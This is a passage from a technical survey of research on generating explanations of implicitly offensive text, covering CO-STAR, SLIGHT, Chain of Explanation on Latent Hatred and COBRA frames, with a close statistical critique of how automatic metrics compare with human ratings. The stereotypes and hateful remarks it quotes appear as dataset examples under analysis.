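In *CO-STAR*, Kwon and Gopalan (2021) tried to make the implied statements less generic by having the model also state what the stereotype is about. New annotators wrote one stereotype for each of 12,075 SBIC posts in a fixed form consisting of a group, one of eight linking words (such as "are", "have" or "should") and the rest of the statement. They also summed up the underlying concept in at most three words, without repeating the stereotype. For example, the concept for the post about all-female casts was "actor gender preference".

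The researchers fine-tuned three versions of GPT-2. One generates the concept before the stereotype, another generates the stereotype first, and a third generates only the stereotype. The researchers compared the outputs by hand for 500 posts because they didn't trust automatic metrics for this purpose.

The model versions produced much the same text for most of the 500 posts and differed in a handful of examples. Given the remark "That's not what a real man would do", the concept-first model generated "gender roles" and then "men should be masculine", which is close to the annotators' "men need to act manly". The version without concepts and the model from Social Bias Frames both generated "men are stupid".

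Writing the concept first can also introduce errors. One joke depends on the stereotype that black fathers abandon their children. The concept-first model labelled it "domestic violence" and then wrote that black fathers are abusive, whereas the version without concepts correctly identified the implied stereotype that they are "not present in their children's lives". Kwon and Gopalan explain that GPT-2 conditions each token on the tokens already written, so a wrong concept can lead it to generate a stereotype that the post doesn't imply. Placing the concept last avoids this, but then the concept can't help the model find the stereotype.

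Kwon and Gopalan report that at least one of their models beat the Social Bias Frames model in every comparison they discuss, with about a quarter as many annotations. They credit the fixed sentence form, but new people had also rewritten the stereotypes, so the form wasn't the only change. They did the comparing themselves and don't report how often each version won. They also couldn't measure agreement between annotators, because each post had only one.

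For 1,010 of the 12,075 posts in their data, the annotators completed the stereotype with the stock phrase "marginalized for a joke", which describes what the post does to a group but not what it implies about them. The models learned to repeat the phrase. For a joke about Japanese bingo players who disappear when they hear "B-29", the stereotype-first model wrote "japanese folks are marginalized for a joke". The concepts it added, "war" and "bombing", were more informative than this stereotype.

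### SLIGHT: writing down the steps

Neither frame records how a listener gets from the words to the insult. Zhang, Naradowsky and Miyao (2022), in *Rethinking Offensive Text Detection as a Multi-Hop Reasoning Problem*, collected those steps in a dataset called SLIGHT. In one of their dialogues, someone says they go to book clubs every week, and the other speaker replies, "Some places with free food, right?" The reply may be a friendly question. A listener who takes offence might reason as follows:

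1. You go to book clubs because of the free food.
2. You love free food and eating.
3. You love eating a lot, which makes you fat.
4. You are fat.

Each example in SLIGHT starts from a personal attribute of the listener, such as "I am a guitar player". Crowd workers then wrote an implicitly offensive remark to that person ("Oh did you learn that by yourself?"), an explicit version with the same meaning ("Your guitar skills are awful") and a harmless remark. They also wrote the chain of steps that links the implicit version to the explicit one. The researchers kept 1,050 of the 2,657 submissions. The chains have three to six steps, with an average of 4.84. About 60% of the steps only rephrase the previous one. Another fifth add a general belief, such as "Eating a lot makes people fat".

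The researchers removed attributes about race, ethnicity and gender to limit the harm the data could do. SLIGHT therefore covers personal slights, and its chains end in statements like "You are poor" instead of stereotypes about protected groups.

Five existing classifiers recognised an average of 89.8% of the explicit insults but only 10.7% of the implicit ones. The comparison is a little unfair because the implicit remarks often don't mention the listener's attribute, which the dataset adds only at the first step of the chain. Without context, a person would probably also call "Oh did you learn that by yourself?" harmless.

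Zhang and colleagues then asked whether a series of small inferences is easier for a model than one large one. They used entailment models, which take two sentences and estimate the probability that the second follows from the first. For a chain of $L$ steps from the remark $s_0$ to the explicit insult $s_L$, they multiplied the probabilities of the steps:

$$E(c) = \prod_{i=0}^{L-1} E_{s_i \to s_{i+1}}$$

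With RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, the product of the step probabilities averaged 11.5%, while the probability of jumping directly from $s_0$ to $s_L$ averaged 7.6%. The product was higher on average even though it shrinks with each added step, so that five steps at 70% each multiply to only 17%. The direct jump scored higher for the shortest chains.

Adding the missing belief to the earlier sentences gave the largest gain, raising the product to 23.5% and the direct jump to 15.0%. In five-step chains, RoBERTa gave a probability of only 23% to the step that introduces the belief and 78% to the next step. The models could handle the rephrasing but often lacked the premise. Some of these premises are false, such as "smart people don't make mistakes", but Zhang and colleagues argue that a system still needs them because people reason with them when they take offence.

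People wrote both the chains and the beliefs in SLIGHT, which is the hardest part of the problem. A working system would have to find a chain by itself and give low scores to far-fetched chains that start from harmless remarks. The experiment didn't test the second requirement because the harmless remarks in SLIGHT have no chains.

### What researchers have done with SBIC since

GPT-2 is now a very old model, and later models do much better on the same posts. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) tested models up to GPT-4 on SBIC posts without giving them any training examples. For part of the evaluation, two of the researchers ranked implied statements by OpenAI's models against those of the human annotators, without knowing which were which. They did this themselves because the rankings from crowd workers, whom they had tried first, varied too much.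 The leading models' statements ranked as high as the annotators' or higher.

The researchers judged the models' outputs to be of high quality across the study's five writing tasks, including SBIC, but the metrics did not reflect this. BLEURT scores showed no overlap in meaning with the references, and BLEU and BERTScore varied without a clear pattern. A good score on SBIC now partly measures how closely a model imitates the short phrases that crowd workers wrote around 2020.

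Other researchers have reused parts of the frame or its corpus, SBIC. *Beyond Denouncing Hate* (2023) asked GPT-4 only whether a post harms a group, which group it harms, and what stereotype it implies. *Social Bias Probing* (2023) took the implied statements from SBIC, removed obscure and duplicate ones, and paired the rest with different groups to test language models for bias. *Adaptive Prompting* (2025) used SBIC as one of three benchmarks for detecting social bias.

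The implied statements can also help train classifiers that don't write explanations. In *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, Muhamad and Sari (2026) trained BERT to give a hateful post a vector close to that of its implied statement and further from that of a similar but harmless post. After training on SBIC, the classifier reached an F1 of 61.8 on *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief and colleagues' collection of implicit hate, compared with 59.7 for ordinary training. When they replaced the implied statements with copies of the posts with some words swapped for synonyms, the score fell to 58.4. But an older method that groups similar posts and needs no written implications scored higher, at 62.5.

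## Chain of Explanation (2022): metric scores compared with human ratings

Sap and colleagues had only hand-picked outputs to show that a bad explanation can get a respectable BLEU score. Huang and colleagues had people rate a sample of machine-written explanations and correlated the ratings with eleven metrics. The explanations were generated with a new input format, Chain of Explanation, which raised the scores on all eleven metrics, though it is less clear that it made the explanations better.

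### The Latent Hatred tweets

The training data came from *Latent Hatred*. ElSherief and colleagues built it from the tweets of American hate groups listed by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation. They took the three most-followed Twitter accounts in each of the list's eight largest ideological categories, which included white nationalist, anti-Muslim and black separatist. These accounts had posted 4.7 million tweets between 2015 and 2017. The researchers filtered out openly abusive tweets, and crowd workers then sorted a sample of the rest into explicit hate, implicit hate and no hate.

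Crowd workers had agreed on the category less than 30% of the time, so research assistants sorted the implicit tweets into six categories. The largest is white grievance (24%), which casts the majority as the real victims of racism. The others are incitement (20%), stereotypes and misinformation (18%), claims of inferiority (14%), irony (13%) and threats (10%). The last three were rare at first, so the researchers added tweets that a classifier had selected and posts from two older collections, one of them SBIC. Their final count is 6,346 tweets, though Huang and colleagues give 6,358.

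For each tweet, annotators named the target group and wrote an implied statement in a fixed pattern: the group, a verb such as "are" or "do", and the rest of the claim. ElSherief and colleagues collected two statements per tweet, but Yadav and colleagues found only one per tweet in the data they used.

### Four lines of input

Chain of Explanation expands the usual training string of tweet, separator and explanation to four parts:

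1. "Given Text:", followed by the tweet;
2. "Is the text hateful? Yes";
3. "The target group is:", followed by the group that the annotators named;
4. "It is hateful because:", followed by the explanation.

One tweet claims that "black people only seem to thrive in white countries". Its third line would name "black people", and its fourth would end with the annotator's statement, "black people can't survive without white people". At test time, the model gets everything up to "because:" and writes the rest.

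The name alludes to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Here the researchers fill in the second and third lines, so the model doesn't work anything out before the explanation. They also fine-tuned the models on these strings, so this isn't prompting in the sense of instructing a model without further training. The second line is the same for every tweet, so it adds no information about any of them.

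Huang and colleagues fine-tuned small versions of five models. BART, which reads the whole input before it starts writing, did best on most metrics. They then removed one element of the format at a time:

| BART's input | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 43.2 | 33.1 | 58.3 | 46.3 |
| All four lines | 61.8 | 52.6 | 70.6 | 54.9 |
| No introductory phrases in lines 1 and 4 | 59.6 | 51.4 | 70.1 | 55.5 |
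| No "Is the text hateful? Yes" | 61.9 | 52.4 | 70.4 | 54.6 |
| No target group | 45.5 | 35.8 | 59.8 | 47.3 |
| Target group guessed by a model | 46.8 | 34.9 | 60.2 | 46.7 |

The full format adds 18.6 points of BLEU-1, but removing the target group takes away 16.3 of them. OPT, a model that reads from left to right, scored 44.2 with the tweet alone and 44.0 with everything except the group. It also scored 44.0 when the group came after the explanation, as expected, because the model had already written the explanation by then.

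The last row is closest to real use, since nobody tells a moderation system which group a new post attacks. Huang and colleagues had a larger OPT model guess the group and gave its guess to BART. BLEU-1 was 3.6 points higher than with the tweet alone, but BLEURT was only 0.4 points higher. Compared with giving BART no group, the guess raised BLEU-1 slightly and lowered ROUGE-L.

### Better explanations or the same words

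Annotators began each statement with the group, so giving a model the group also gives it the start of the reference. One tweet tells Mexicans that people come to the United States "because you couldn't build it", and the annotator's statement was "mexicans are incompetent". ElSherief and colleagues' own GPT-2 model wrote "mexican people do not build things", which is a fair account of the tweet but shares no word with the reference, so BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L are both 0. If the model is given the group "mexicans" and writes "mexicans do not build things", BLEU-1 rises to 0.20 and ROUGE-L to 0.25, although the claim hasn't changed.

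By a rough calculation, supplying the right group name could add about 12 points of BLEU-1 over the whole test set, most of the 16.3, without changing what the explanation says about the group. ElSherief and colleagues print six of the annotators' statements as examples, and 8 of the 30 words in them name the target group. When Huang and colleagues had a large BART model generate only the group, its BLEU-1 was 54.1, so supplying the right name would correct about 46% of those words, which gives $0.46 \times 8/30$, or about 12 points. Six statements are a tiny sample, and BLEU-1 is only a stand-in for the share of correct names.

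Knowing the target group can also help the model understand the tweet. For a tweet warning that "soon white people will not be a majority anywhere", GPT-2 named whites as the target and wrote "whites have been driven out of the country". The annotator had named minorities and written "minorities want to take over the world". ElSherief and colleagues count the two as aligned in meaning, which seems generous because GPT-2 repeated the tweet's grievance, while the annotator identified the accusation behind it. A model told that the tweet targets minorities is much less likely to make that mistake. Some of the gain is therefore probably real, but it arises because an annotator has already done part of the interpretation.

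The choice of baseline also matters. Huang and colleagues used greedy decoding and compared their results with ElSherief and colleagues' greedy GPT-2, which had a BLEU score of 42.3. ElSherief and colleagues also tried beam search, which extends several partial sentences at once and picks the best at the end. This gave 58.9 without any information about the target group, almost exactly what GPT-2 reached with the full Chain of Explanation (59.0). However, they generated three candidates and kept the "highest scoring" one, without explaining whether the score was the model's own probability or the match with the reference. If it was the match, the 58.9 is inflated. There is some reason to suspect this, because random sampling also beat greedy decoding by 13 points in their results, whereas it had lowered the BLEU-2 of implied statements on SBIC.

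### Three raters and 68 explanations

For the human study, Huang and colleagues randomly selected 100 explanations from BART's output with all four lines. Raters saw the tweet and the explanation, and scored the explanation from 1 to 7 on two measures. *Informativeness* was how relevant the explanation was to understanding why readers would find the tweet hateful, and *clarity* was how clearly the explanation was worded.

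The researchers first hired crowd workers with approval rates above 98% and more than 5,000 completed tasks, but Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.1. They discarded these ratings and hired three experienced research assistants, whose alpha was 0.224 for informativeness and 0.230 for clarity. That is still low. If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single rater, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

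$$\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

which for three raters and an alpha of 0.224 comes to 0.46. Even a metric that measured informativeness perfectly would then be expected to correlate with these ratings at only about $\sqrt{0.46} = 0.68$. (The researchers used medians instead of averages, so this is an approximation.) A correlation of 0.5 looks better against a ceiling of 0.68 than against 1.

Chain of Explanation also removed explanations on which the raters disagreed, following a rule from an earlier study. The rule counts a rating of 5 or more as good and a lower one as bad, and drops an explanation if the numbers of good and bad ratings differ by one or less. With three raters, an explanation is kept only if all three rate it good or all three rate it bad. This left 68 of the 100. The rule makes the ratings more trustworthy, but it removes the borderline explanations, which are probably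 the hardest for a metric to score accurately. The correlations would probably have been lower for all 100.

All 100 explanations came from the version of BART given the correct group. The study therefore has no ratings of what BART wrote from the tweet alone, and it can't show whether readers would have noticed the 18.6-point gain. It also tests the metrics on few explanations that name the wrong group, the error the format mostly removes.

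### How far the correlations separate the metrics

The table gives Huang and colleagues' Spearman correlations for five of the eleven metrics, with rough 95% intervals calculated for 68 explanations. The NUBIA metric uses a neural network to combine several comparisons of the two texts.

| Metric | Informativeness | 95% interval | Clarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.31 | 0.08 to 0.51 | 0.15 | -0.09 to 0.38 |
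| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.09 to 0.52 | 0.18 | -0.06 to 0.40 |
| BERTScore | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.47 |
| NUBIA | 0.48 | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| BLEURT | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.19 to 0.59 |

The intervals use Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation $r$ to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{interval: } z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

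For BERTScore and informativeness, $z$ is 0.354 with a margin of $1.96/\sqrt{65} = 0.243$, so the interval for $z$ runs from 0.111 to 0.597. This corresponds to correlations from 0.11 to 0.54.

Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the correlations may rest on fewer than 68 items. With 68, a correlation of 0.25 would be significant at the 5% level, but the paper doesn't mark BLEU-2's 0.25 or ROUGE-2's 0.27 as significant. About 54 items would fit better, and the researchers may have reached a smaller number by applying the agreement rule separately to each kind of rating. With 54 items, BLEURT's interval for informativeness would run from 0.27 to 0.68.

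BLEURT and NUBIA scores clearly have some relation to how informative these raters found the explanations. The difference between BERTScore (0.34) and BLEU-1 (0.31) is far too small to interpret, so the study gives no reason to prefer BERTScore to a simple count of shared words for judging informativeness.

BLEURT's lead over BERTScore is harder to assess. Their intervals overlap heavily, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, because both metrics scored the same explanations and their errors are linked. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, a standard test gives a 2% probability of a gap this large between two equally good metrics; at 0.6, the probability is about 10%. With eleven metrics in the comparison, one was also likely to come out ahead partly by luck. BLEURT is the best guess for the top metric from these data, but a second sample could easily put BERTScore or NUBIA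 first.

Huang and colleagues put more emphasis on another difference, reporting that BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L correlate significantly better with informativeness than with clarity. On the same kind of test, however, the difference between BLEU-1's correlations with informativeness (0.31) and clarity (0.15) falls just short of significance at the 5% level. The two ratings have a correlation of 0.75, so an explanation's clarity rating predicted its informativeness rating better than any of the metrics did.

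### The same test on other explanations

Huang and colleagues took their two rating questions and their agreement rule from *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021). That study used Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which events make others more or less likely. In one diagram, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Eighty-five people each described three diagrams in their own words, and a second group rated a selection of the descriptions. The best-rated descriptions served as references.

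BLEURT also had the highest correlations with human ratings in the study by Clinciu and colleagues, at 0.39 for informativeness and 0.34 for clarity. BERTScore had 0.37 and 0.33, BLEU-1 had 0.31 and 0.24, and ROUGE-L had 0.29 and 0.21. BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L again correlated better with informativeness than with clarity, although Huang and colleagues describe their own finding as contrary to this study. The uncertainty is about as large as in Huang and colleagues' results. Clinciu and colleagues mark 0.24 as significant and 0.23 as not, which would fit a sample of about 70 explanations. With that sample size, the confidence interval for BLEURT's 0.39 would be roughly 0.17 to 0.57.

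The examples show a familiar weakness of metrics that count matching words, which can score a poor explanation above a good one. "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake" got the top rating of 7 for both clarity and informativeness but only 0.19 on BLEU-1. A description of another diagram that ends "cost then buys??" got 2 for informativeness and 0.28 on BLEU-1. BLEURT ranked the two correctly, at 0.52 and 0.30. It also gave a low score to "The grass is getting wet", which raters found perfectly clear but uninformative.

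The two small studies have the same winner, but a much larger one ranks the metrics differently. *e-ViL* (2021) collected ratings of 3,566 machine-written explanations for questions about images, asking whether each explanation justified the answer. BERTScore correlated best with these ratings, at 0.29, followed closely by the word-matching metric METEOR. BLEURT had a correlation of 0.25, ROUGE-L 0.24 and BLEU-1 0.22. With so many explanations, the margin of error for each correlation is about 0.03 either way.

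The type of explanation mattered more than the choice of metric. BLEU-1 reached 0.40 on one of the three collections in *e-ViL* but only 0.03 on another. The researchers suggest that explanations in the lower-scoring collection are more speculative, so a good one can be worded in more ways. Explanations of implied meaning probably have the same problem, because a tweet can support several readings, each with many wordings.

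Such comparisons are often highly uncertain. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) repeatedly resampled summarization data and recalculated the correlations between metric scores and human ratings. The confidence intervals were wide, and many newer metrics showed no statistically significant improvement over ROUGE. BERTScore did, but only in some settings.

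### Later tests on harmful language

Later studies of harmful language have mostly addressed different questions instead of repeating the test on a larger sample. The same team reused its rating questions in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024), with a chatbot as the rater. For *HateXScore* (2026), three experts judged explanations of posts from *Latent Hatred* and two other collections to check the paper's own new measure.

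Yadav and colleagues had 20 people rate explanations of 17 SBIC posts written by Tox-BART, a fine-tuned BART model, and by zero-shot GPT-3.5. The raters found Tox-BART's explanations more specific (3.67 against 3.27 out of 5) and judged that they had the right target group 78% of the time, against 49% for GPT-3.5. On the full test set, Tox-BART also scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE-L, but GPT-3.5 scored higher on BERTScore (90.1 against 64.5).

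The researchers attribute the gap to BERTScore's tolerance of vague wording. For one post about shoplifting, GPT-3.5 wrote only "Racist stereotype about black people", which uses words similar to those in the references but does not name the stereotype. Blank answers may explain more of the gap, since BERTScore rarely falls as low as 64.5 for real sentences and some SBIC posts have no reference. On *Latent Hatred*, where every post has one, the same two systems scored 89.5 and 90.1. The human ratings may also be biased, because the raters saw the reference and the correct group before scoring and may have favored explanations that resembled them.

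Overlap metrics did worse on counterspeech, where a reply can take many forms. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025) compared BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and BERTScore with 26 annotators' ratings of relevance, factuality, cogency and correctness. Across all the systems, the strongest of the 16 correlations was -0.26, between BLEU and factuality, meaning that replies with higher BLEU scores tended to be rated less factual. About one in 16 comparisons would pass the 5% level by chance, and the paper finds no statistically significant correspondence overall.

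Model judges don't need a reference, but they aren't yet an obvious replacement for metrics that do. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open-weight models score about 1,400 replies that experts had already rated. The highest Spearman correlation was 0.42, for coherence, in the same range as BLEURT's results on explanations. The best kappa was only 0.19. Correlation can be higher than kappa when a judge ranks the replies fairly well but uses the scale differently from the experts, for example by giving every reply an extra point. When Alali and colleagues turned the same model's scores into preferences between pairs of replies, its kappa for coherence rose to 0.35.

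When asked directly which of two replies was more coherent, two of the models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76, but neither exceeded 0.21 with the experts. Agreement from a second model is therefore poor evidence that the first is right. All 12 models date from early 2025 or earlier, so stronger models may do better.

A scoring model can also give an explanation a low score because it states a post's offensive meaning, even though that is its purpose. Reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer, usually learn to favour inoffensive text. *HARM* tested them on 370,788 machine-written explanations of offensive posts. Some explanations drew only on the post, others also on human labels, and a third set on what annotators had written about the post's meaning. The reward models gave systematically lower scores to explanations with more human context, which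 were often more offensive because they spelled out what the post implied. "This remark may be hurtful to some people" could then score higher than "this implies that women are less qualified", though a moderator could learn what the remark implies only from the second.

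## COBRA frames (2023): explaining intent, power and reactions in context

A remark can be kind in one setting and insulting in another. "I'm impressed that your English is so good!" is praise when a teacher says it to a student in a language class. When a white American says it to a Black colleague in a meeting, the colleague may infer that the speaker expected worse. The models trained on Social Bias Frames and *Latent Hatred* receive only the text of a post, in some cases with its target group, so they would have to explain the remark the same way both times. In *COBRA Frames*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added a description of the setting to the input and asked for a fuller explanation that covers the speaker's intent, the difference in power and the likely reactions of the people concerned.

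### Two frames for one compliment

A COBRA frame (short for "contextual bias frame") consists of a statement, its context and an explanation. The context gives the situation in two to eight words, the speaker's identity and the listener's identity. The explanation has seven fields, all in free text, whereas Social Bias Frames had only two free-text answers. Zhou and colleagues fill in every field for the compliment in both settings:

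| Field | Teacher to student, English class | White speaker to Black listener, workplace meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | to give a compliment | to give a compliment |
| Target group | none | Black folks |
| Power dynamics | none | racial power differential |
| Implication | the listener has done well | non-white people are not native English speakers |
| Emotional reaction | happy | annoyance, anger |
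| Cognitive reaction | more confident in speaking ability | avoid the speaker |
| Offensiveness | harmless | microaggression |

*Intent* is what the speaker is trying to do. *Implication* is the biased or stereotyped meaning that the listener or the target group receives, which the speaker may not have intended. A frame needs both because, as with the compliment, the intent can be the same in the two columns while the implication differs. *Target group* is the group that the statement refers to or attacks, which can include the listener. *Offensiveness* is the type of offence, named in one to three words, such as "sexism". Zhou and colleagues don't define a list of types or a cutoff between offensive and harmless.

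The other three fields come from social psychology. For *power dynamics*, Zhou and colleagues draw on Leticia Nieto and Margot Boyer's work on oppression, which describes privilege as depending on the identity in question. A gay man, for example, tends to have more privilege as a man and less as a gay person. The two reaction fields draw on a 2014 study by Kevin Nadal and colleagues of how transgender people react to microaggressions. The *emotional reaction* is the short-term feeling. The *cognitive reaction* covers the lesson someone draws, what they do next and the long-term harm of hearing such remarks repeatedly. This field therefore combines thoughts and behaviour, which Nadal and colleagues list separately.

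The boundaries of the power field are also unclear. The table lists "none" for the English class, although a teacher has obvious power over a student. That makes sense if the field covers only privilege that comes from social identity. But in Zhou and colleagues' example about lowering standards to hire more women, the power field mentions both gender and the relationship between employer and candidate.

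The COBRA frame for the hiring sentence separates the speaker's view from the listener's more fully than "women are less qualified" does. It describes the intent as avoiding underqualified hires, out of worry that gender quotas will lead to them. The implication is that women can't be as qualified as men and that trying to hire them works against finding good candidates. Women could feel angry that the speaker dismisses their qualifications, and may avoid jobs with men like him. A moderator can see both the defence the manager would probably offer and the meaning women may hear. But the intent is a guess, since the manager may never have thought about quotas.

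### Contexts and explanations from GPT-3.5

Zhou and colleagues found no collection of statements with both contexts and explanations, so they had GPT-3.5 write them:

1. They took 13,000 statements tagged as offensive from ToxiGen, a collection of subtly toxic statements about minority groups that GPT-3 had written.
2. GPT-3.5 wrote three plausible contexts for each statement. Each prompt contained five examples from a set of 50 that the researchers had prepared by hand.
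3. For each pair of statement and context, GPT-3.5 filled in all seven fields, after seeing three complete frames from a hand-prepared pool of six.

The resulting COBRACORPUS has 32,582 frames for 11,648 different statements. "Microaggression" is the most common type of offence, at just over a quarter of the frames. Just over a tenth are "not offensive" in their context, although ToxiGen had tagged all the statements as offensive.

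Human raters checked samples of the output. At least two of three raters found the context plausible for 92% of 500 statement-context pairs, and only 1% of the contexts were nonsense or completely implausible. Three raters also judged how likely each explanation was, given the statement and its context. In a sample of 567 explanations, a majority accepted 97%, and all three accepted 84%.

Zhou and colleagues report that pairs of raters agreed on 89.1% of these explanations, with a kappa of 0.78. This kappa is high because it sets chance agreement at 50%, as if raters were equally likely to accept and reject, which gives $(0.891-0.5)/0.5 = 0.78$. However, the acceptance rates imply that about 94% of the individual judgements were positive. Two raters who accepted explanations at random at that rate would agree 88% of the time, and a kappa corrected for this would be only about 0.1. This doesn't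 affect the high acceptance rate, but raters seldom rejected the same explanations, so whether an explanation got three votes depended partly on how strict its raters were.

Raters can also accept an explanation that isn't very good. For the statement "America is a melting pot hence why Chinese are here", GPT-3.5 wrote that Chinese immigrants are only there because of a "melting pot" of cultures. This mostly repeats the statement, but two of the three raters accepted it. Zhou and colleagues observe that people tend to explain implications better, whereas the model sometimes reuses the statement's words. For "There are a lot of radfems in the USA", the model wrote that anyone who doesn't support radical feminism is wrong, and all three raters rejected this reading. The suggested correction was that the country has many supporters of radical feminism.

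People wrote only the examples in the prompts, so a high score on COBRACORPUS means that a model writes like GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues leave a comparison with human-written frames to future work. For *HateMirage*, Kasu, Biradar and colleagues (2026) also used a model to write the references. GPT-4 wrote a target, an intent and an implication for each of 4,530 hateful comments that repeat debunked claims, and two reviewers checked 10–15% of each batch. In *HateMirage*, "implication" means an effect on society, such as stirring up communal tensions, so scores for this field aren't comparable with scores for COBRA's field of the same name.

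### Training CHARM

GPT-3.5 cost about one cent per frame, so the researchers trained a cheaper model, CHARM, to do the same job. They started from FLAN-T5, an open model that Google had trained to follow instructions. Like BART, FLAN-T5 processes the whole input before generating text.

The input is a single sentence: "This is a conversation between [speaker] and [listener] in [situation]: [statement]". In one example, a man meets a woman at her workplace and asks, "Excuse me miss, are any of your bosses here?" The output is one long string, with each answer between an opening and a closing tag that name the field:

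1. intent: the speaker wants to find someone in authority;
2. target group: the listener, and women;
3. implication: women can't be in charge, so he needs to speak to a man;
4. power dynamics: a gender difference between speaker and listener;
5. emotional reaction: they could feel angry or condescended to;
6. cognitive reaction: women who are bosses might try to seem more like bosses, or become more confrontational;
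7. offensiveness: microaggression.

Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss on the output. Unlike the Social Bias Frames models, CHARM generates its verdict last, so a sound implication can improve the verdict and an invented one can make it wrong.

Zhou and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 31,000 frames. They kept about 1,000 for testing and made sure no statement appeared in both sets. Their default model, XL, has 3 billion parameters. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

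### Why intent scores 54.6 and cognitive reaction 18.7

CHARM XL's scores vary widely from field to field:

| Field | Average words in the corpus | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 15.0 | 54.6 | 64.7 | 0.947 |
| Power dynamics | 10.5 | 54.5 | 70.2 | 0.938 |
| Implication | 19.7 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 0.917 |
| Target group | 3.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 0.940 |
| Offensiveness | 2.1 | 30.2 | 48.8 | 0.899 |
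| Emotional reaction | 16.8 | 23.0 | 31.5 | 0.897 |
| Cognitive reaction | 22.1 | 18.7 | 26.8 | 0.886 |

Part of the gap between CHARM's scores for intent and for reactions comes from stock phrases, rather than from a better ability to infer intent. The intent begins with "The speaker is trying to" in both frames that Zhou and colleagues print from their prompt, and in their sample outputs. If two intents of 15 words share only this opening, they have 5 of 15 words and 4 of 14 word pairs in common, so BLEU-2 is $\sqrt{5/15 \times 4/14} = 0.31$. CHARM would get 31 points for an intent that was entirely wrong. The power field has a similar formula, "power differential between speaker and", which makes up about half of a typical answer and would be worth about 47 points, while the cognitive reactions have no common opening.

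Reactions also allow a wider range of good answers. The reference reaction for the Black colleague is "avoid the speaker". "Stop contributing in meetings" is just as believable, but it shares no word with the reference and gets a BLEU of 0. Human acceptance rates for each field would help show how much of the gap comes from such cases, but Zhou and colleagues report only rates for all fields combined.

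*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), a later collection of Reddit comments, provides some evidence that a comment can have more than one valid explanation. Three annotators described the main toxic implication of each comment by choosing from fixed options, such as who it is about and whether it concerns their behaviour or their nature. Among 47 English comments that the annotators agreed had a toxic implication, the three descriptions were identical for only 4%. Agreement rose to 43% when the researchers corrected slips and counted answers that were all true at once, and to 79% when they also counted differences that the annotators regarded as valid readings. For a comment on the earthquake in Turkey, for instance, two annotators both answered correctly, although one picked out harm to Muslim Turks and the other the bad behaviour of President Erdoğan.

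For the remaining fifth of the comments, at least one annotator thought that another had misread the text. An answer that matches a single reference poorly can therefore be either a good alternative or a bad answer. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, an older model, on these comments, and its mismatches were of both kinds. It matched at least one annotator in 23 of the 47 cases. In many of the others, its free-text description fitted an annotator's reading although its choices from the fixed options didn't. But in 14 cases it found no implication, which can't be explained by differences in wording.

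BERTScore barely distinguishes between CHARM's model sizes. From the smallest model to the largest, which has about 140 times as many parameters, the averages are 0.907, 0.910, 0.917, 0.918 and 0.917. Rescaling against a baseline score for unrelated sentences would make the differences easier to see. With a baseline of 0.85, for example, 0.907 would become 0.38 and 0.918 would become 0.45, but Zhou and colleagues don't give a baseline. Average BLEU rises from 31.2 to 36.2, but for cognitive reactions and offensiveness the 780-million-parameter model scores higher than the two larger ones. Without human ratings for each size, we can't tell whether readers would notice the difference.

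### Adding and removing the context

To measure how much the context contributes, the researchers trained another XL model on the statements alone. They also tested the standard model without the context. Human acceptance in the last column means all three raters found an explanation likely. The raters judged output for the same 100 examples each time.

| Context in training | Context in testing | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | Human acceptance |
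|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 33.0 | 47.6 | 66.5% |
| yes | no | 31.0 | 45.0 | 70.8% |
| yes | yes | 35.7 | 49.5 | 75.5% |

The model given context throughout scores best on every measure, beating the model given no context by 2.7 points of BLEU and 8.9 points of human acceptance. It remains below GPT-3.5, whose explanations got unanimous approval 84% of the time, although on a different sample.

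The middle row is more surprising because training with context and testing without it lowers both BLEU and ROUGE-L but raises human acceptance by 4.3 points. The model that scored best on these two metrics had the lowest human acceptance.

One possible reason is that COBRACORPUS has almost three frames for each statement, so a model trained without context gets the same input paired with several different explanations. It can reduce its loss by favouring wording typical of all of them, which overlaps fairly well with any one reference but may not fit the situation. The model trained with context may have learned to write a more definite explanation, which readers can accept even when its wording is further from the reference.

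The 4.3-point rise in acceptance is uncertain, however. Zhou and colleagues report the first value as 66.54%, which can't come from 100 yes-or-no judgements, so they presumably counted individual fields. A hundred frames have at most 700 fields. If all 700 judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 4.9 points on this rise and about 4.7 points on the 8.9-point gain from using context throughout. The experiment is good evidence that context helps, but weaker evidence that people and metrics rank the two versions tested without context in opposite orders.

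### Remarks that change their meaning with the setting

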